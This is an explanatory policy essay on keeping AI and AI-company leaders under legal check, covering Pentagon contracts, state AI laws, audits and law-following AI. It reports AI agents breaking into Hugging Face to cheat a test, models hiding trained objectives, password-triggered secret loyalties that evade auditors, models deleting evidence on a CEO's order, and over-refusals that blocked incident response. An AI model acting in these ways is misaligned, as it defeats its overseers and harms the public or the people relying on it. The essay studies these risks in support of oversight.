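Lin has the better argument on sabotage, since the government gave her no evidence that Anthropic had attempted or planned it. The D.C. Circuit asked whether built-in refusals could make a model unreliable for military work, which was easier for the Pentagon to show. Refusals could have that effect, but developers train every leading model to refuse some requests. In its request for a rehearing, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor." On the majority's reading, the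 Pentagon could probably also exclude a supplier whose model refused unlawful orders, if it feared the model would misjudge which orders were lawful.

The Pentagon could have rejected Claude without either designation. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In Lin's case, the government argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor, since its model might be inside another company's product. Lin pointed out that the memorandum never mentioned this concern and that existing rules already restrict subcontractors.

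### What remains in force

The two rulings leave Anthropic excluded from Pentagon work but not from the rest of the government. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the § 3252 designation and related agency actions, while the Pentagon can use § 4713 to remove Claude from its contracts. A contractor has to remove Claude only after a contracting officer directs it to in writing. The aircraft maker could therefore keep using Claude for customers' emails even if it had to stop using Claude on a fighter jet.

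Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a prediction. The government has also appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. The two sides were still in litigation in late November and had announced no settlement.

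### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. In a statement soon afterwards, it said it would not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. The first two limits sound like Anthropic's, but OpenAI accepted a clause permitting all lawful purposes and tied the limits largely to existing law.

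According to the extracts OpenAI published, the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This promise is narrower than Anthropic's prohibition because the Pentagon's directive doesn't ban weapons that select their own targets. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. If a court agreed, a president could not loosen them by rewriting the directive, but any gaps in the rules at signing would remain.

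After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their contract in early March to bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from brokers. This goes further than current law as the Defense Intelligence Agency reads it. But because the ban is limited to "intentional" surveillance, it might not protect Americans whose messages an agency collects while watching foreigners.

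OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters and have its own security-cleared staff involved. If those staff can see enough of what the Pentagon does, OpenAI may be better able to detect a breach than Anthropic was, even though OpenAI's prohibitions are weaker. Outsiders can't judge this, because OpenAI has published only parts of the contract. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater", but OpenAI was a competitor that had just won a deal with the Pentagon, a customer Anthropic had lost.

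Other companies reportedly accepted similar terms. According to press accounts, xAI agreed in February to allow all lawful uses on classified systems, and Google signed a classified agreement in April that discouraged the two disputed uses but gave the company no right to veto lawful operations.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic authority as well as reliability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut the military's budget, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. If a few companies supply the best AI, they could decide through their private rules which lawful operations the armed forces can carry out. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a vendor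 reserving control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on.

This is a good argument for choosing another vendor, or for requiring a supplier to disclose every restriction before the military relies on its model. It is a weaker argument for punishing a company that disclosed its restrictions from the start and offered to help with a handover. The Pentagon's spokesman, quoted by the radio station WFMD, also said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, prohibiting these two uses would have barely constrained the Pentagon, and the dispute was mainly about who had the right to impose the prohibitions.

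Anthropic argues that the law has fallen behind what AI can do. For example, the rules on searching intercepted messages were written for human analysts. The civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT made a similar argument about surveillance law in support of the company in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). But a company is an unreliable protector of the public's rights. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, and a future chief executive who needed the revenue could give up the last two.

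The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. It has also argued that people's privacy should not depend on negotiations between a technology company and the government, since either may have reasons to give it away. EFF wants Congress to write the protections into law, which would answer the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives and bind every supplier. But Congress has not yet closed even the data broker loophole.

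### Buying from someone else

Anthropic's refusal kept its model out of two uses, at least formally, but it did not bind the Pentagon. Lin's rulings left the government free to change vendors. In her March decision, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she wrote that everyone agreed the Pentagon could stop using Claude and look for a vendor that would allow all lawful uses.

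Suppose five companies could each supply a suitable model, and each had an independent 80% chance of refusing an illegitimate use. The chance that all five would refuse is only about 33% (0.8⁵). The real chance is probably lower, because the other four would be less willing to refuse after seeing the first lose billions for refusing. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

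A refusal is more effective if the supplier offers something no one else can. In April, weeks after the designations, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and the National Security Agency, part of the department that had called Anthropic a security risk, had reportedly begun to deploy it. That kind of advantage may last only until a competitor catches up. It also doesn't help much against surveillance, since a government can use an open-weight model for that without a supplier's consent.

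Without the dispute, voters and legislators would not have seen the Pentagon's demand or the negotiators' emails, which are now in a court record. To stop the Pentagon from avoiding a limit by changing suppliers, Congress would have to require the same limit in every AI contract. Hegseth's January memorandum used the same method for the opposite purpose by requiring every contract to allow any lawful use.

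## Holding the leaders of AI companies to account

Even if Congress put the same limits in every government AI contract, those limits would not bind the people who build the models. The chief executive of an AI company does not need a contract to use its systems. A chief executive can use a new model inside the company long before customers have access to it, and can ask engineers for a version that does not refuse any request.

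Companies already keep some of their strongest models from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to staff and chosen partners because it considered a general release too dangerous. That was a reasonable precaution, but it left one company to decide who could use the model to find weaknesses in other people's software.

A model can also do harm before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to cheat on the test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests would also miss a chief executive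 who had used the model privately before testing began.

Most AI law begins to apply when a company offers a product. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a report on a new model when they "deploy" it, meaning they make it available to a third party. The EU AI Act's introductory text exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to its products and don't affect anyone's rights. Using a model to plan a seizure of power would affect people's rights, so the exemption would not apply, but the European Commission would have to discover that use before it could act.

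### Duties that reach inside the company

SB 53 covers some internal use of models. A developer with a model above the compute threshold and annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before using a model extensively in-house. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and cover only the assessments the company chooses to make.

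New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes duties similar to California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first of the three state laws to make developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and the public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. But the developer still hires the auditor, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that the audit requirement begins only in January 2028.

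The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Most leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| Rule | What outsiders learn | Who learns it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The safety framework, risks from internal use, and serious incidents | The public sees the framework; the state emergency office gets the rest in confidence | Internal-use summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
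| New York's RAISE Act | The safety framework and serious incidents | The public and the new state office | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, plus an auditor's findings | The public, the state emergency agency and the attorney general | Incidents from January 2027, the framework and yearly audits from January 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Risk assessments, test results and security measures | The Commission's AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market |

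### Whether any rule names the leaders as a risk

None of these rules explicitly treats misuse by a company's own leaders as a risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

- give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
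- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

If a chief executive told a model to disable the army's communications, the attack would probably fall outside the law's definition, however much damage it did, because a human would be overseeing it and the model would be obeying its developer. A bloodless seizure of power might also fall below the threshold for deaths or damage. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws substantially harmonised, so the other two probably have the same gap.

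The EU code comes closer. Signatories must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An appendix also gives concentration of power as an example of a further risk, but does not mention companies' own executives.

A legislature could close the gap by adding misuse by the developer's own officers to the definition of catastrophic risk. A company would then have to explain publicly how it guards against misuse by its chief executive, and in Illinois an auditor would have to check whether it does so.

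State penalties are small for companies of this size. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, enough to rent a 20,000-chip cluster for about nine hours at the $5.60 per chip per hour that Sastry and colleagues used for GPT-4. Illinois allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. By contrast, the AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

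A state lawsuit can hurt a company by forcing it to hand over internal documents. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A president cannot dismiss Bonta, so state enforcement is especially valuable if a company's leaders have allies in the White House.

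Congress might remove that protection through the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants stricter state laws to survive. The new Congress will have to settle the bill's wording.

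### Employees who report their bosses

An engineer may notice something that the company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 bars a developer from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who can investigate. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and brief their officers and directors every quarter on the reports it receives, except any officer or director whom a report accuses.

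Only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents are covered, so an engineer who discovers that the chief executive has reserved 5,000 chips for a private project may not qualify. Older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation, but reserving the chips may not be illegal.

SB 53's list of protected recipients also omits journalists and outside evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, the dismissals have weakened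 outside evaluation, whatever OpenAI's reason for them.

### The White House accord and the invited evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check its controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord does not set a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

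According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to aim for the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027.

These controls are designed to catch a model that misbehaves, for example by hacking systems it should not touch. They are less suited to catching an executive who misuses an obedient model. A board committee can restrain a chief executive only if he doesn't control the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors.

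Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine. But it directly pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators has written an open letter objecting to commercial ties of this kind.

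OpenAI's safety programme, announced on 16 November, brings in METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. The evaluators can see some unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic who says none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

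Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He is right about access, since few companies make their employees get approval before talking to colleagues.

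A bigger limitation is what the evaluations test for. Apollo will examine whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, but a model secretly loyal to the chief executive might be doing exactly what the chief executive intended. Evaluators with access to training data could still come across such a loyalty, though nobody has asked them to look for one.

### Controls that a regulator could require

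Forethought recommends that AI companies disclose how they use their compute and adopt security measures that hold up even against senior executives. A regulator could turn this into specific duties, starting with a log of internal use:

1. The software that assigns jobs to chips records who started each job, which model it uses, how many chips it needs and its stated purpose.
2. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so that anyone who deletes or changes an entry leaves a break in the chain.
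3. An outside body receives a copy every day.
4. An auditor compares the log with the number of chips the company owns.

A company with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours each day. If the log accounts for only 2.35 million, the missing 50,000 would be enough to run about 2,100 chips all day. Some of that gap will come from idle or broken chips, so an executive could hide a small project in it, or label a large project "safety research". The auditor needs to sample jobs and read what people asked the model to do, because a request for advice on discrediting a judge looks like any other job in a list of chip-hours.

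A regulator could also require several people to approve access to the weights or to an unrestricted model. Companies have good reason to keep unrestricted models, because researchers use them to find out what a model could do in the wrong hands. The approvers might be the head of security, a senior safety researcher and a trustee from outside the company. This is multiparty control on a smaller scale, and it likewise fails if the chief executive can dismiss the approvers. The rule must also bind the administrators who run the servers, or one of them could copy the weights without approval. The EU code already requires signatories to plan for theft by insiders.

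Separate development teams make it harder to build a secret loyalty into an AI system. If one team prepares the training data, another runs the training and a third tests the result, an executive must recruit accomplices in each team or deceive its members. If each person who sees the evidence has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of 30 people does so is 96%. If AI systems loyal to the executive replace 25 of those people, the chance falls to 41%. A company that automates its research could therefore lose the protection of separate teams, even if its organisation chart stays the same.

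Reports should go to several outside bodies, such as a state regulator, the European AI Office and an independent evaluator, so that an executive who wins over one can't silence the rest. Each body should receive the original log, because a company that writes its own summaries could omit the same computing job from all of them. However, each additional recipient could leak trade secrets. Anthropic gives commercial sensitivity as a reason for not publishing information about its compute and training.

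### Looking for a secret loyalty

An auditor can look for a secret loyalty in an AI model by testing its behaviour, searching its training data or examining its internal workings. One simple test is to give the model two versions of a damaging document, identical except that one names the company's chief executive and the other names a rival, and compare how it handles them.

The best-known trial of such methods involved a hidden objective, though not loyalty to a person. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, even when this made its answers worse. They first gave it invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to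 conceal its objective. The model also exploited biases it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general objective instead of a list of tricks.

Four teams that knew nothing about the objective had three days to investigate. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found it. Their methods included searching the data, testing the model's behaviour and using sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into patterns that people can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, as a customer would, and didn't find the objective. Four teams are a small sample, but the result supports giving auditors more access than customers have.

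Later tests have used AI systems as auditors. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent found the same objective in 13% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many attempts raised the rate to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models that have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them, including secret loyalty to a country. Models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents were easier to catch than those that had learned it from examples. Models trained more thoroughly not to confess were also harder to catch.

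These experiments show that auditors can find some hidden objectives without knowing what to look for, but not how often they would catch one that experts had tried hard to hide. The teams in the 2025 trial knew that something was wrong with the model, and its objective affected ordinary answers. The trial also included no model without a hidden objective, so it did not measure how often auditors would report one that wasn't there.

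A chief executive's engineers could test versions of the model against the auditors' tools and keep one that passed. They could also make the loyalty appear only after a password. If the password is four random words from a list of 50,000, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possibilities, and an auditor who tried a billion a day would need about 17 million years to try them all. Searching the training data would be more promising, because the engineers probably had to train the model on the password. But the company supplies the data and could leave those examples out. A signed training log of the kind Liu and Sharma built would make the omission harder. The auditor would also need to check that the model in use has the same hash as the one the company submitted, since the company could submit a clean copy.

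### When leaders switch the controls off

One objection to all these controls is that a chief executive can order his staff to disable them. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but replies that he could not remove government oversight on his own and that other safeguards would be hard to remove once people were convinced of their value. It adds that leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, and safeguards could keep such an opportunity from arising.

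The reply is strongest when outsiders notice a breach quickly and can act on it. An independent body that receives the compute log every day will know within a day that the log has stopped, but if it receives only a summary every three months, an executive who disables the log just after sending one may have nearly three months before anyone asks. Outsiders also need the power to respond. Critics saw at once that OpenAI's evaluators had less access than Altman had promised, but the promise was voluntary, so the company was free to break it and did.

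Company leaders also find it harder to remove controls on their own power while they depend on their staff. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The staff defeated a formal check on the chief executive, but they could use the same power against one who dismantled safeguards. They would lose that power if AI systems could do their jobs.

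California's SB 53 is weakest as a check on a company's leaders when they have the federal government's support. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A president who wanted a private arrangement with an AI company could use such a contract to release the company from some of its duties under the act.

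## Keeping a legal check when AI replaces officials and soldiers

OpenAI's staff could force the return of a dismissed chief executive because the company needed them. Governments need people too, and some refuse to break the law. In September 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's White House counsel, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the Internal Revenue Service, a list of hundreds of political opponents to investigate. Walters consulted the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and locked the list in a safe. If the White House had controlled software that chose whom to audit, the audits could have begun immediately.

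Refusal doesn't always stop an order. A year later, the attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating Nixon, and the next official in line carried out the order. But getting around a refusal takes time and attracts attention, which can give courts and legislators a chance to act.

### Six hours in Seoul

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all National Assembly members, 151 of 300, demands it, so to keep his decree in force, Yoon had to stop the Assembly from voting.

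| Time | What happened | Where people held back |
|---|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law on television | |
| About 23:00 | The army bans all political activity, and police guard the Assembly's gates | Police let members in for about half an hour before closing the gates again |
| About 23:50 | Helicopters land special forces at the Assembly | By his own account, an officer controlling Seoul's airspace had withheld clearance because nobody would explain the flight's purpose |
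| About 00:30 | Soldiers break windows and enter the building | Staff block the corridors with furniture, and the soldiers do not fire |
| About 01:00 | All 190 members present vote to end martial law | |
| About 04:30 | The cabinet lifts martial law | |

Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Yoon disputed this, but the Constitutional Court accepted Kwak's account. The soldiers never cleared the chamber. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, from a different command, testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading to the Assembly.

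In April 2025 the court unanimously removed Yoon from office. It said the Assembly was able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. A criminal court later sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection.

Reluctance to obey was only part of the reason the attempt failed. Legislators climbed fences to get into the building, and crowds surrounded it. Many soldiers obeyed up to a point, and courts convicted several generals for their part. But the vote came only about 70 minutes after the helicopters landed. Machines could have prevented the vote if they had needed no clearance to fly and had emptied the chamber when told to.

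Human loyalty also worked against the law. On 3 January 2025, about 200 presidential security personnel stopped investigators from arresting Yoon under a court warrant. The investigators arrested him on 15 January, when most of the guards stood aside. A machine that reliably obeyed court warrants would have let the investigators through the first time.

### Laws that assume a person carries out the order

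American military law requires soldiers to obey lawful orders. They must presume an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. Following an order is no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known it was unlawful. In 1971 a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering 22 Vietnamese civilians at My Lai, although he said he had been following orders.

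An officer who commands a drone remains liable, but the drone itself can't be court-martialed, and it replaces people who would have had to consider their own liability. Suppose an unlawful order must pass through six officers, and each has an independent 80% chance of passing it on. The order gets through 26% of the time. If software that always complies replaces four of the officers, the order gets through 64% of the time.

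Civilian officials also face personal liability. An official who wilfully deprives someone of constitutional rights commits a federal crime, so a subordinate who doubts an order has good reason to ask a lawyer first. This protection already has gaps, because a president can pardon federal crimes and courts often shield officials from lawsuits. In 2024 the Supreme Court also gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. If software replaces the subordinates, the president may be the only person left to prosecute, and this immunity could prevent that.

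Some duties apply only to employees. Since 1998, federal law has barred the president, the vice president and their staff from requesting a tax audit of a particular person. Any tax-service employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general. An AI program that received the same request would have no duty to report it.

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to use the armed forces to enforce the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president send troops if, for example, he considers that unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts.

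The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 covers the use of "any part" of the Army, so sending Army robots to police a crowd would probably violate it. But it wouldn't cover robots belonging to a civilian police agency. Because courts are slow, the act also depends on commanders and military lawyers objecting beforehand. In September 2025, nearly three months after troops arrived in Los Angeles, a federal judge found that the government had violated the act by using them for police work, and the government appealed.

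### An AI that refuses illegal orders

Law-following AI is designed to serve its user loyally but refuse to break important laws, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gives the instruction. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose it in *Law-Following AI* for AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based work as competently as a human expert. They would require it at least where the stakes are high, as in government. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and argue that a government staffed by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

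O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can already read ordinary legal texts with some reliability. Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code, but an AI agent could look up the relevant statutes and court decisions, track changes to them, and consult a lawyer in hard cases. If a White House aide gave the agent Dean's list, it could find the 1998 law and refuse to open the audits. Designers could also make it report the request.

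O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties of their own, much as the law does with corporations, and would require the people responsible for the agents to ensure they are designed to comply. The agents' duties would define what they must refuse to do. But nobody can imprison an AI system, so any real penalty has to fall on its developer or the agency that uses it.

Giving AI legal duties is also difficult because many laws depend on human concepts, such as intent, that are hard to apply to it (*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, 2026). The crime of depriving someone of constitutional rights, for instance, requires wilfulness. A legislature could avoid the problem by requiring AI to refuse any act that would be illegal if a human official did it knowingly.

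*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) proposes that someone verify, before AI agents receive government power, that they obey the law even when told not to. The developer can test a model before selling it but may never see how an agency uses it on a classified network. The agency can see how the model is used, but the head of government may control the agency. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would be a better verifier than an executive agency because the president cannot dismiss its head. The office would need access to classified systems and the right to test models again after every update.

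### Splitting command and using several suppliers

Forethought also proposes limits on who can command military AI, in case the AI's own judgement fails. Under one arrangement, junior officers would each control a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general would need their cooperation to use a large force. This would preserve the role that Colonel Cho played in Seoul. Under the other, a large group of weapons could act together, but only after several people approved the order. Bigger changes to the weapons' objectives would need more approvals, and a court could veto unlawful orders.

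Either arrangement would be too slow for shooting down missiles, so a legislature might apply it only to domestic operations. The legislature would also have to decide how many weapons one person may control. Forethought proposes that nobody should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, but notes that some coups have succeeded with just a few battalions.

A more speculative rule would ban fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, leaving human soldiers to deal with any uprising. Witnesses could easily recognise a violation. But the soldiers in Seoul could have removed the legislators without shooting anyone, so the rule should also cover seizing people and blocking buildings.

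Forethought also wants armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers. If one supplier's systems had a secret loyalty, the other suppliers' systems could monitor and resist them. This protects a government against a disloyal supplier, but it does little against a head of government who gives every supplier the same instructions.

Finally, government AI should not serve partisan interests. A request to plan a party's election campaign is easy to rule out, but other requests are harder to judge. An AI that helps a minister decide where to build hospitals might be helping the ruling party win marginal seats, and the minister is unlikely to disclose this.

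### Unclear law, missing restrictions and wrong refusals

South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to rule that Yoon's declaration of martial law was unlawful. A robot sent to remove members from the Assembly would have had minutes to decide whether to obey, but it could have refused without deciding whether martial law was valid. The constitution lets martial law restrict the press, public assemblies, the executive and the courts, but does not mention restricting the legislature. Designers can prepare for cases like this, and Forethought recommends that many independent teams test military AI on a wide range of scenarios before deployment.

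The person giving the orders may also control how the law is written or interpreted. Hungary's parliament passed the amendments used against Pride marches in 24 hours, and an AI that followed only the newest statute would have enforced them. An AI that also applied constitutional and European law might have refused, but someone has to decide which laws take priority. In February 2025 President Trump ordered all executive-branch employees to treat his and the attorney general's legal opinions as controlling. If an agency configured its AI to do the same, the AI would accept an order as lawful whenever the president said it was.

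People sometimes refuse lawful orders because they think the orders are wrong, and an AI that strictly follows the law would not replace that check. Letting the AI also refuse on moral grounds would give its developer's opinions influence over an elected government. O'Keefe and colleagues consider law a more legitimate standard than a developer's choice of values. Their argument is persuasive while courts and legislatures are independent, but less so once a leader controls them.

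An agency could also deploy a model without the restriction. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) treats refusals as a defect and aims to eliminate them from models for military use. Its test set excludes queries about illegal activities, so its goal is compatible in principle with law-following AI. But an agency could also remove a model's refusals to help with illegal activities. A statute could make it a crime to deploy an unapproved model, and remote attestation could show which version is running, but both safeguards need an inspector the agency cannot turn away.

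The opposite danger is an AI that refuses lawful orders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked its requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to a statement quoted in the Live in the Future blog post *The Alignment Tax*. Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model instead. A government under attack might not have an alternative ready. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) found that no model refused more than 1.7% of questions about military rules, but that refusals tended to concentrate in serious matters such as when troops may attack and how they must treat detainees.

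Even an accurate system would wrongly refuse many lawful orders if illegal orders were rare. Suppose an agency gives its AI a million orders a year, 100 of them illegal, and the AI refuses 99% of the illegal orders and 0.1% of the lawful ones. It would correctly refuse 99 orders and wrongly refuse about 1,000, so officials would soon learn to treat a refusal as a fault.

One remedy is to let a human override an AI's refusal, but only by signing a record that goes to an outside body. The system would then block an illegal order until someone accepted personal responsibility for it, which would restore part of the check that officials and soldiers provided. A president could still find a loyal official to sign and promise them a pardon. In a few extreme cases, such as an order to arrest legislators to prevent a vote, the AI could refuse with no override allowed, but it might then disable a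 lawful government if it misread the situation.

### What current models refuse

Few experiments have tested whether models refuse unlawful orders, and most of them use invented requests. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment in which Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful targeting orders and proposed using refusals to measure whether a model follows the law. The paper argues that refusing explicit violations may not be enough, because real conflicts also include many unclear cases.

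A model that refuses more often also does not necessarily understand the law better. In *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of military decisions, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of prompts and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%, but Claude had the higher legal-compliance score.

A January 2026 experiment came closer to a real chain of command. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) gave 16 models the job of monitoring staff messages at a fictional company, with instructions to obey its chief executive and protect its profits. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud and, after meeting the chief executive in the basement, had written that he was trapped and bleeding. The chief executive told the models to delete the employee's messages.

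Each model faced the scenario ten times. Models suppressed evidence in 105 of the 160 runs. Twelve of the 16 models did so in at least half of their runs, and the other four never did. GPT-4.1 complied every time, while GPT-5.2, a later model from the same company, tried to get help every time. This was a single scenario with heavy pressure to obey, and the models may have suspected a test, but the results show that models can differ greatly in how they respond to the same criminal order.

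Whether a model refuses also depends on how a user presents the request. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on 138 authoritarian requests at six levels of difficulty. Claude and GPT refused every direct request, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. At the hardest level, the models received routine programming tasks in software with an obviously repressive purpose, and all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social-credit database. Most work in an automated ministry would probably resemble these routine tasks more than open requests for repression.

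Newer models seem to do better. *The Alignment Tax* copied results for 20 models from the test's public leaderboard in July 2026. Resistance ranged from 0% for Llama 4 Maverick to 91.3% for Claude Fable 5. The post's text contradicts its table in places, so these figures are provisional.

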